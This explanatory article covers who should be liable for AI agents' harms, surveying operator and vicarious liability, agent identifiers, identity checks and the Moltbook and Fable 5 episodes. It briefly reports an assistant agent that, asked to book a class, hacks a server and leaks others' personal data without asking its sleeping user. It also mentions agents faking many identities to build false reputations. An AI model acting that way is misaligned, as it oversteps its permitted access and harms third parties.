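# Holding the person or company behind an AI agent responsible for what the agent does

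## Why penalties are sent to the people behind AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, accounts or other software to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision of each step. A person might ask one to compare washing machines and order the best, and a company might let one answer customers, edit a database or write code. An agent that does damage has no money to pay for it and cannot be a defendant in court, so someone else has to be held responsible. Lawyers and engineers disagree about who that should be, but many of their proposals start from the idea of tying every agent to a person or company and penalizing that person or company.

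### Agents, instances and the parties around them

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI agents from chatbots and traditional software. A chatbot interacts only with its user, while an agent also acts on the world beyond the user, for example on a flight-booking website. An agent can also work from instructions that leave out many details, instead of running a fixed procedure as traditional software does.

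One agent can run as many copies at once. An *agent instance* is one running copy, with its own task, memory and permissions. Chan and colleagues compare instances to the running programs that an operating system tracks, because two instances may use the same model but serve different users and behave differently, so they may deserve different treatment. An instance need not correspond to a particular piece of hardware, since a provider can process several instances' requests together on one chip.

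This makes it hard even to count agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who taps "Yes" once to let an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on another company's model, and a cluster of small open-source agents probes the router and the nearby access points. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the routing. The householder cannot tell whether the assistant was one actor or eighteen.

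An AI agent involves several parties. The *developer* trains the model or builds the agent product. Other firms supply the tools it uses, the platform it runs on and the cloud that hosts it. The *operator* is the person or company that runs the agent and gives it its task and access (EU law calls this party the "deployer"). There may be a separate end user, and the agent can also harm outsiders who never agreed to its use. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a 2026 column by the technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency, lists much the same parties and says each controls only part of the whole.

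An agent's *principal* is the person or company that it acts for and that could face a penalty for its actions. This is often the operator. Inside a firm, it is less clear who the principal is. Chan and colleagues point out that the employee who uses the agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them could each bear some of the responsibility.

### Why a penalty aimed at the agent misses

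In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. When he took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own advice, The Business Times reports. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and made the airline pay. Had it accepted the argument, Moffatt would have been left with a claim against a chatbot that had no money to pay him.

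A legislature could remove the legal obstacle by letting agents own property and appear in court. Agents would still be hard to penalize in practice, because an operator can copy, rename or delete one in seconds. Two older lines of research, neither about AI, explain why this matters.

**Whitewashing** means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines it on the early internet, including the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in a support group. When the group threw her out, she joined another with a new story, and then another.

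Their model is a game of many rounds. In each round, the players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up the past conduct of every name.

Suppose first that nobody can change names. The players can then keep up full cooperation if each of them cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed this rule last round, and defects against anyone who broke it. A player who cheats scores 2 points that round instead of 1. In the next round, the cheat must cooperate to get back into good standing while their partner defects, so the cheat scores −1 instead of 1. Cheating therefore gains 1 point and then loses 2, provided the cheat is still in the game. If a share α of the players leaves after each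 round, cheating brings no net gain as long as 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, which means that no more than half of them leave.

If players can rename themselves freely, a cheat can take the 2 points, come back as a newcomer, and meet a partner whose rule is to cooperate with newcomers. The cheat never suffers the loss, so the rule no longer deters cheating.

A harsher convention can survive, in which established players treat every newcomer badly for a while so that players lose something by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than this one. But honest newcomers are treated badly because dishonest players can rename themselves, which is a serious drawback in a marketplace where thousands of agents may be a day old.

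They discuss two solutions. Charging an entry fee for each name lets others trust newcomers, but it shuts out people who would gain little from joining. The other solution is what they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An issuer gives each person exactly one pseudonym for a given setting, unconnected to their real name, so they stay anonymous but can't escape their record by changing names.

**Sybil identities** are identities that one party runs while pretending to be many different parties. A Sybil attack uses them at the same time to outvote, out-review or outnumber everyone else, unlike whitewashing, which goes through names one after another. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) concludes that a computer network can almost never detect this without a trusted authority to certify identities.

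Without such an authority, the only direct way to show that two names belong to two parties is to set a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. But the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ different parties. If the network tests names at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machines for each test and create unlimited false identities. Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones fails too, because an attacker who gets enough false identities accepted can use them to approve as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have equal resources and coordinate perfectly, conditions that no large network meets.

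AI agents make the problem worse. Some systems for humans tie each account to a face, an iris or a web of acquaintances, assuming that a person has only one of each. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on agents and blockchains, notes that neither kind of proof works for agents, because they have no body and anyone can easily copy them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an agent registers many identities, has them endorse one another and builds up clean histories, until another firm's vetting agent finds what looks like a popular, well-reviewed supplier. The paper proposes giving each human one root credential and binding every agent to a human principal, so that a reputation system can disregard endorsements that all lead back to the same person.

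### Moltbook in early 2026

The best-known example is Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only, with humans invited to watch. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz then found that anyone could access its database, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of about 88 each. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI.

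The widely repeated figure of 88 agents per owner is a poor description of a typical owner. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined Moltbook, told Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. (An earlier report, eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, has him claiming 500,000.) Moltbook's count was just over 1.6 million by then, so without his million the average falls to roughly 35. The ratio is still fairly good evidence of how easy it is to register an agent, since Nagli also told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes.

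An independent count gives a much smaller population. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined public posts and comments up to 10 February and found 55,932 agents that had written something and 18,651 owner accounts, or about three agents per owner. But these accounts are handles on the social network X, and nobody had verified the people behind them. Of the handles, 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that people opened many of them to serve as owner accounts. The number of people could be well below either count of owners.

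Li also found four accounts that had produced 32% of the comments in the first part of the period, nearly all of them on a single day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The accounts therefore seem clearly coordinated, and Li thinks they had one controller. But the wording of their comments varied more than an ordinary account's, which fits a single controller less well. Li acknowledges that several operators, or one using deliberately varied prompts, could have produced this variation.

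Banning any of these accounts would have had little effect on its owner and would have left at least part of the source of the behaviour in place. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of Moltbook, reports that operators wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, manner and posting rules, though some wrote strict instructions and others left the agent considerable freedom. Spam or manipulation by an agent on Moltbook could therefore be its operator's doing.

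### Three links between the harm and the penalty

Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers and Douceur's certifying authority both tie a name to something its holder cannot create at will. For AI agents, the obvious choice is a person or a registered company. A person has one legal identity, and setting up a new company, though not hard, takes more than typing a new name. Chan and colleagues compare the arrangement to a car's licence plate, which can be traced through a registry to a driver. The plate doesn't have to show everyone the driver's name, and an agent's record could likewise stay sealed until, say, a court needed it.

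The idea has commercial backers. When Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, a Meta executive praised it as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. In Li's data, the link from an agent to its owner had led to an X handle.

For a penalty to reach someone it can hurt, three links have to hold:

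1. **From the action to an agent or credential.** Investigators must be able to show which agent instance acted, or at least which credential it used (the digital key or token that lets an agent act under a given name).
2. **From the credential to the right principal.** The record must lead to the person or company that really controlled the agent, and the evidence must stand up if they deny it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, lists an owner who disclaims an agent's actions among the threats it has to meet.
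3. **From the principal to something they can lose.** This may be money, a licence, a valuable account or their liberty.

Moltbook was weak at all three. Its open database exposed every registered agent's token, so anyone who found the tokens could post as any agent. Its owner records led to handles that might belong to anybody. An owner who lost an account could open another.

Weaknesses along the chain also multiply. If investigators can tie a harmful act to a credential half the time, and tie that credential to the right person half the time, a wrongdoer has only a one in four chance of paying any penalty. Even then, he can't pay more than he has.

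A penalty on the principal works by changing what the principal does beforehand, such as choosing a more reliable agent, giving it less access or checking its work. Whether the agent itself behaves differently is a separate matter. In the Business Times column's example, a woman tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information in the process. According to its recorded reasoning, it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. All three links could be perfect in that case. A fine might well lead her to restrict the next agent, but it could have stopped this one only if the agent had given weight to the prospect of her being fined when it decided what to do.

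The debate includes four views on who should be responsible for what an AI agent does. One is that the operator should be liable, because it chose the task and granted the access. Another is that the developer should be liable as well, because it shaped how the agent behaves. Arbel and colleagues want the law to penalise agents directly, through a new kind of company that AI systems run and humans own. Others would let certain agents operate with nobody identified in advance, because requiring a name has drawbacks.

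## The case for making the operator pay

The operator chooses an AI agent's task and access, decides how closely anyone watches it, and keeps the money it earns or saves. No other party is in this position. A developer often doesn't know what a particular customer will do with an agent, and the people it harms may not know that it exists. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who uses an agent to analyse scans, perhaps without the patients' knowledge. If the agent misreads a scan, leaving the patient to bear the loss does nothing to prevent such errors, because the doctor could have checked the result but the patient had no way to be more careful.

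Excusing operators would also reward them for replacing people with software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that people should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human. If a company uses AI for work that would make a human a fiduciary (someone who must put a client's interests first, such as a trustee), it should owe its clients the same exacting care. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, argues that because a company is liable for its human writers' errors, letting it blame the same errors on faulty AI would give it a reason to stop hiring writers even where the AI was no better.

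Few supporters of this view would hold only the operator responsible. Ayres and Balkin would also hold designers and hosts to a standard of reasonable care, and Herbosch would apply the stricter rule to developers. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, want "the companies behind AI Agents" to be responsible, mainly meaning the firms that build and sell them. All of them reject the idea that an agent's independence excuses the people who deploy it.

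### Why employers pay for their employees' mistakes

Courts have long made employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. Alan Sykes gave a classic economic account of it in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984).

Vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for harm its employees cause, matters much more when the employee can't pay. If the employee could pay, it would matter little whom the victim sued, because wages would be higher if the employee carried the risk and lower if the employer did. When the employee can't pay, a business without vicarious liability would escape part of the cost of its own activity, so it would take too few precautions and grow too large.

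An AI agent is the extreme case of an employee who can't pay, and it also lacks employees' other reasons to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the law enforces a human agent's duty of loyalty through remedies against that agent, and Desai and Riedl point out that software isn't aware of penalties the way a person is. A penalty's effect therefore depends on how well the operator can control the agent.

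Desai and Riedl think an operator can control software better than an employer can control a person. Engineers can make an agent report information to its user and leave it little room to disobey, and online services can refuse any request that lacks the right credentials. Kolt (2026) is less confident. He argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

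Desai and Riedl discuss a difficult case, OpenClaw, an agent that can run any command its user could run on the user's computer. An operator can't contain it just by telling it about only a few approved services. But somebody chose to install an agent with that much access, and supporters of operator liability would say the law should hold them liable for that choice.

### What the operator will pay to prevent

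Suppose a company's agent has a 10% chance, over a year, of doing $1,000,000 of damage to other people, perhaps by deleting a client's records. For $30,000, the company could have an employee approve the agent's riskier actions, cutting the chance to 2%.

If the company has to pay for any damage, the precaution cuts its expected liability from 100,000 dollars to 20,000 dollars. The precaution costs only 30,000 dollars, so the company takes it. If the company didn't have to pay for damage, it would keep the 30,000 dollars and leave other people with 80,000 dollars of avoidable expected losses.

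Liability doesn't lead the company to take every possible precaution. If the employee's checks cost 90,000 dollars, more than the harm they would prevent, the company would do better to run the risk and compensate any victim. That would also cost less for society as a whole.

So far, the example assumes that every victim can find the company and prove the case. Let *q* be the share of harms for which that happens. The precaution now saves the company only 80,000 × *q* dollars, so it is worth buying only if

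80,000 × *q* > 30,000, or *q* > 0.375.

With the one-in-four chance of tracing a wrongdoer from the earlier example, *q* falls to 0.25. The precaution then saves the company 20,000 dollars but costs 30,000, so the company doesn't take it.

One solution is to raise the penalty to make up for the harms that nobody traces, an idea economists associate with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied it to court awards in *Punitive Damages* (1998), arguing that the defendant should pay the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. At *q* = 0.25, the company owes four times the harm, or 4,000,000 dollars, for each harm that someone traces to it. Because it pays for only one harm in four, it pays an average of 1,000,000 dollars per harm.

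| Share of harms traced (*q*) | Penalty for each traced harm | Company's expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it, including the 30,000 | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | Yes |
| 0.375 | 1,000,000 | 37,500 | 37,500 | Indifferent |
| 0.25 | 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 | No |
| 0.25 | 4,000,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | Yes |

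A penalty of slightly more than 1,500,000 dollars would be enough to make the company take this precaution. The fourfold penalty is needed for more expensive precautions, because it makes the company willing to spend up to 80,000 dollars for the same reduction in risk.

The multiplier is harder to use in practice. A court sees only the harms that somebody traced, so it can't easily tell how many others there were. The right multiplier also differs between operators. A well-known company that puts its name on its agents might have a *q* close to 1, and under a fourfold penalty it would pay about four times what it should.

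Larger penalties also give operators more reason to hide. If a company without the precaution could cut its *q* from 0.25 to 0.10 by covering its tracks, it would save 15,000 dollars in expected liability under ordinary damages and 60,000 under fourfold damages. Some operators also don't have 4,000,000 dollars to pay. Better tracing avoids most of these problems. In this example, raising *q* from 0.25 to 0.5 would make the company take the precaution under ordinary damages.

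### Strict liability and negligence

The example uses *strict liability*, which means the company pays for the harm however careful it was. According to Herbosch, operators face only claims for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care, under current US law. Courts can judge what is reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge in a 1947 case, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. In the example, the company could have spent $30,000 to prevent $80,000 of expected harm, so it was negligent if it didn't.

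Strict liability and negligence both give the company a reason to take the precaution. Even with the precaution, a 2% chance of harm remains, which is an expected loss of $20,000. The company bears that loss under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence because the company has met its duty.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how many agents companies run. Suppose an agent earns a company 40,000 dollars a year before the costs of precautions and accidents. Under negligence, the company spends 30,000 dollars on precautions and makes a profit of 10,000. But other people still lose 20,000 dollars a year on average, so everyone taken together is 10,000 dollars worse off. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for those losses too, which would bring its costs to 50,000 dollars, so it wouldn't run the agent.

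One complication, Herbosch notes, is that AI can benefit people who never pay for it. A safer self-driving car, for example, protects other road users. If the company's agent brought outsiders benefits worth 20,000 dollars a year, it would be worth running after all, but strict liability would stop the company from running it. He suggests insurance schemes or public subsidies for such cases, so that victims don't have to bear the loss.

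Strict liability also makes cases easier to prove. A victim who claims negligence has to show what the operator should have done and that failing to do it caused the harm, which is difficult without records of what the agent did. Herbosch suggests courts could treat keeping these records as part of the duty of care.

He nevertheless prefers negligence for operators, because a court can adjust the standard to what the operator knew. A doctor using a simple diagnostic tool with clear warnings about its limits would face something close to strict liability. The owner of a self-driving car, who can't anticipate all the ways it might fail, would face a more lenient standard. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, argues instead that whoever deploys a model should be strictly liable for what it does. It bases this proposal on the law on farm animals, which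 makes owners pay for the damage their animals do regardless of anyone's intentions.

### Tool or employee?

A court could hold the operator responsible by treating the agent as a tool or as something like an employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others, favours the first approach. Its commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way its user did not anticipate, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other tool.

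The Restatement's definition of agency also supports making the operator pay. Desai and Riedl explain that the definition requires both the principal and the agent to agree to the relationship, and software can't agree to anything.

Whether the law treats an AI agent like an employee or like a tool affects what a victim has to prove. An employer pays for an employee's carelessness even if it hired, trained and supervised that employee well, whereas someone who uses a tool carefully generally isn't negligent when the tool causes harm. An operator might therefore have more protection from liability when it uses an AI agent than when it employs a person to do the same job.

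Ayres and Balkin would close this gap by borrowing from agency law. Courts would judge the program's behaviour by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the human principal responsible if it fell short. Where a law requires intent, courts would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law usually considers a defendant's state of mind to protect human freedom, for instance so that fear of a libel suit doesn't stop people from speaking, and that a program has no such freedom to protect.

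Scholars disagree about how far to take the comparison with employees. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Anat Lior wants legislatures to amend agency law to recognise programs as agents. Desai and Riedl fear this would lead to legal personhood for software and give companies a new way to limit their liability. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts can treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and attribute it to people, without making the AI a legal person.

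### Contracts, chatbots and California's AB 316

The law is more settled on contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to make contracts. Under Connecticut's version, which Ayres and Balkin quote, they can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. If an agent overpays for a washing machine, its operator can't escape the contract merely because no human reviewed the order. Forged and unauthorised orders raise separate questions.

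Desai and Riedl explain that sellers need this protection because nobody could rely on an agent if principals could keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the others.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 ruling on the chatbot that gave a traveller wrong advice about bereavement fares, applies a similar principle to information. According to the passage that Desai and Riedl quote, Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", which would have excused mistakes by its human staff too. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without taking reasonable care.

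The ruling is good evidence that an operator can't pass its duties on to a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about autonomous agents, because this chatbot only answered a question, and small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. It also doesn't settle whether an operator that took reasonable care would be liable.

California has gone further by passing a statute, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the law firm Baker Botts says took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill added *section 1714.46* to the state's *Civil Code*. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

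AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so a victim still has to prove negligence or another basis for the claim. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation and foreseeability. PolicyRisk's *California AB 316* explains that they can also show that other people or companies were at fault. The company in the example could argue that a power cut destroyed the client's records, that the developer supplied a defective agent, or that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

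A company might use the same facts to argue that the agent acted on its own and that nobody could have foreseen what it did. AB 316 bars only the first argument, so how much the law helps victims will depend on how courts treat the second.

Victims face other obstacles too. Herbosch finds no general duty of care that applies to everyone who runs an AI agent. Doctors owe one to their patients, and anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care, but in other cases the duty depends on the relationship between operator and victim. Negligence law also sometimes denies compensation for purely financial loss. If the company's agent costs a stranger $1 million in lost sales without damaging any property, the company might owe nothing and have no financial reason to take the precaution.

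### When a careful operator could not have foreseen the harm

Suppose the company takes the precaution, but the agent still does $1 million in damage in a way the company had no reason to expect. Making the company pay seems unfair. The threat of liability also wouldn't have made it more careful, because it had already taken every precaution it knew to be worth the cost.

One reply is that many operators could have foreseen more than they admit. Herbosch points out that negligence requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general category of harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* similarly argues that developers shouldn't escape responsibility just because the particular chain of events was new or obscure. A company that lets an agent edit clients' records can foresee that the agent might damage them, even if it can't predict which command will do it.

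This reply doesn't cover every case. The woman in the Business Times column asked her assistant to sign her up for a class, and it hacked a server to do so, which an ordinary user could hardly have expected. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of Kolt's article, draws on agency law to suggest a rule for those who design, deploy and supervise agents, but it notes that agency law, too, limits liability to foreseeable harms.

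Supporters of strict liability also reply that if neither side was at fault, someone innocent has to bear the loss anyway. The company chose to run the agent and profits from it, while the victim may have had no choice. The company can also treat the remaining risk as a business cost of about 20,000 dollars a year and perhaps insure against it, whereas a victim could lose 1,000,000 dollars without warning. Paying for unexpected failures also gives the company a reason to look for new precautions or to stop using agents for dangerous jobs.

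This argument is fairly strong when the operator is a company with many customers. It is much weaker for a householder who gains little from an agent, doesn't understand how it works and can't spread a large loss across a business. It also gives little reason to make either of them pay for a model defect that only the developer could have found or fixed. Herbosch's proposal accounts for these limits by expecting less of operators when an agent is too complex for them to understand and making the developer strictly liable for most of the harm.

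## Agent identifiers and identity checks on operators

The company in the example buys the precaution only if more than 37.5% of the harms its agent causes are traced back to the company. Supporters of agent identifiers want to raise that share. An *agent identifier* is a record attached to one agent instance that describes the instance and links it to a responsible person or company.

### What an identifier holds

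Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose a record with two parts, a unique string and a set of attributes. In the simplest version, the first half of the string identifies the system, such as a particular version of ChatGPT, and the second half identifies the instance. The attributes can be anything another party might need to know. They suggest starting with a link to the system's safety documentation, a link to a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or that it created.

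An aircraft's tail number works similarly. It identifies a single plane, but an inspector can use it to look up both that plane's incident history and facts about every plane of the same model.

Existing identifiers don't reliably identify an individual agent across services. A service can give a user's software an access token, but the token works only with that service, so nobody can use it to show that the agent spamming a forum is also the one overloading a search engine. IP addresses change, and several people can share one. A user account doesn't distinguish between agents that the same person runs.

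An agent's identifier doesn't have to include the operator's name, so connecting the two takes *identity binding*, which Chan and colleagues divide into two steps in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. First, someone authenticates the person or company, for example by checking a passport. Then someone links that identity to an agent instance or to its actions. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds. For example, a bank might know who its customer is but have no record of which payments her agent made, or a website might log everything an agent did but have its owner registered under a false name.

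*Certification* adds claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a task. The identifier holds these certificates alongside any link to a legal identity.

A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't make the checks it claimed to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

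### Who issues it and who can read it

The obvious issuer of identifiers is the *provider*, the company that runs the model for its customers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A provider can generate a new identifier whenever a customer starts a new session. If the customer reloads an old session, Chan and colleagues would keep the old identifier, because its past incidents are still relevant. But a provider can't detect every new instance. For example, if a customer pastes an old conversation into a new session, no record links the two.

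Anyone who receives an identifier needs to know that it is genuine. An attacker could alter it in transit, forge one in a provider's name, or copy a genuine one onto a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and recipients can detect a forgery by checking the provider's digital signature. To prevent copying, the provider has to tie the identifier to the messages that the agent sends. These measures don't ensure that the record is accurate, since the provider might have linked the wrong document or account.

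A shop might learn that a real person is responsible for an agent without learning that person's name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone needs it for legal action, much as internet service providers identify their customers in criminal investigations. They don't specify who should be entitled to request the name, or on what grounds.

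Anthropic's identity checks already rely partly on an intermediary. According to Anthropic, the verification company Persona holds the ID and selfie, but Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to give the data to anyone else unless a valid legal process requires it. This keeps the operator's name from a shop the agent deals with or a person it harms, but not from the provider. A stricter intermediary would also make the provider ask for permission to see the records.

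Any database that links agents to their operators' names is a target for thieves and overreaching governments, which is one reason some people want certain agents to stay anonymous.

### From a phone log to a name

*IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical scam in which someone tells an agent to defraud people by phone. The agent starts several sub-agents, some of them with other providers, to make the calls. If a victim has only an entry in their phone's call log, the police would need five records to trace the call to the person who instructed the agent.

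| Who holds the record | What they must have recorded | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The number and time of the call | The telephone company |
| Telephone company | The calling agent's identifier, stored with the call | The sub-agent's provider |
| Sub-agent's provider | The identifier of the agent that started it | The original agent's provider |
| Original agent's provider | The account that ran the agent | The customer's identity check |
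| Company that checked the customer | The legal identity behind the account | The operator's name |

The police might need a warrant to see the providers' logs. If the telephone company had stored only internet addresses, the police could still try to trace the caller through internet service providers, but that could take longer. Chan and colleagues therefore claim only that identifiers might save time in this case.

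Small gaps matter in a chain this long. If each of the five is present and correct 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, the police can complete the chain 59% of the time. At 80%, they can complete it only 33% of the time. At those odds, the company in the example would buy the precaution in the first case but not in the second.

Providers also have to keep the records long enough for victims to discover the damage. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the company required 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it could study attempts to get around its safeguards. If a provider deleted its logs after 30 days, a victim who discovered the damage three months later might be able to identify the provider but not the operator.

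Even a complete chain shows only whose account ran the agent. Someone might have stolen the identifier or hijacked the agent, so Chan and colleagues warn investigators not to treat identifiers as conclusive evidence.

### Know-your-customer checks

The last record in the chain exists only if someone verified the customer. In a *know-your-customer check*, a service verifies who its customer is before serving them. Banks have been required to do this for decades. Some AI providers and online platforms now make similar checks, which differ in scope and timing.

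**Model providers.** Anthropic asks for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. It accepts passports, driver's licences and national identity cards but not student cards or employee badges, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. The selfie is meant to show that the document belongs to the person presenting it. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that only selected users face the check, either when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks, so an ordinary customer might never have to prove who they are. OpenAI also verifies people's identities before giving them access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

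Many websites ask only for a login, which may be tied to a pseudonym. Platforms have a commercial reason to ask for more when customers worry about who they are dealing with. Ride-hailing companies, for instance, verify their drivers because some passengers would otherwise be afraid to get in the car. Fraud is another reason to ask for more. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream computer-generated music.

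US rules require a bank to collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account, and to verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov argues that laws against money laundering might also require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. He wants banks to establish who built and owns an agent, confirm what the customer has allowed it to do, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Existing fraud detectors look for departures from normal human habits, so they could be unreliable when an agent moves money every day.

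A regulator can fine a bank that fails to check a customer properly, but the fine doesn't compensate people harmed by that customer's agent. Gorelov, an industry adviser, thinks US payment rules may also not make banks liable for losses caused by an agent that a customer authorised, and that the company supplying the agent could become liable if it acted improperly. These are predictions, and he cites no ruling that settles them.

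It is less clear who pays when a model provider checks an operator's identity badly. According to Forrester, Anthropic is the "data controller", which means it is responsible for how the identity data is used. That responsibility protects the customer who hands over a passport, but not a stranger defrauded by an operator with a forged one. The stranger would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the provider owed them a duty of care, which is difficult when the two have never dealt with each other. Unless the law changes, a provider has little financial reason to pay for better checks to protect outsiders.

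### The shutdown of June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 showed how little a provider may know about its customers. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States. The government was concerned about a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed that this justified the order.

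The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it shut off both models for everyone. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

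Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* treats this as a failure of identity infrastructure, which turned an order about some users into a shutdown for all of them. That is a fair reading, but an ordinary identity check wouldn't have solved the problem. Driver's licences, which Anthropic accepts, often don't show the holder's nationality, and knowing which company holds an account doesn't reveal the nationality of the employee using it. Anthropic would have needed to verify every user's nationality before the order arrived.

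The shutdown is weaker evidence about whether investigators can trace harm, because they can spend weeks finding out who is behind an account, while Anthropic had to decide immediately whom to let in.

### How far practice has got

Governments and standards bodies broadly agree that agents should be traceable. An international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents' risks. Under one of these, "traceable identity", each agent has a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that expire, cover only certain actions and can't pass to another agent. In its own framework for agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants organisations to extend identity management to agents so they can track each one and establish who is accountable for it. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people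 can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certificates.

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre has asked companies how existing standards for identity and authorisation could apply to agents. In July, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, started a group on the same subject with backing from 54 governments, Biometric Update reports. These bodies can specify how an agent should prove its identity, but governments still have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who don't.

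Companies' products are well behind these plans. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents and looked for documents describing how each one identifies itself:

- For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.
- Seven had developers who publish both a stable "user-agent string", the short text with which a program names itself to a website, and the internet addresses that the agent uses. A website can compare the two to detect an impostor.
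- Six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser, along with home or local internet addresses, so that their visits looked like a person's.
- One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, put a cryptographic signature on each request, which a website can check against a key that OpenAI publishes.

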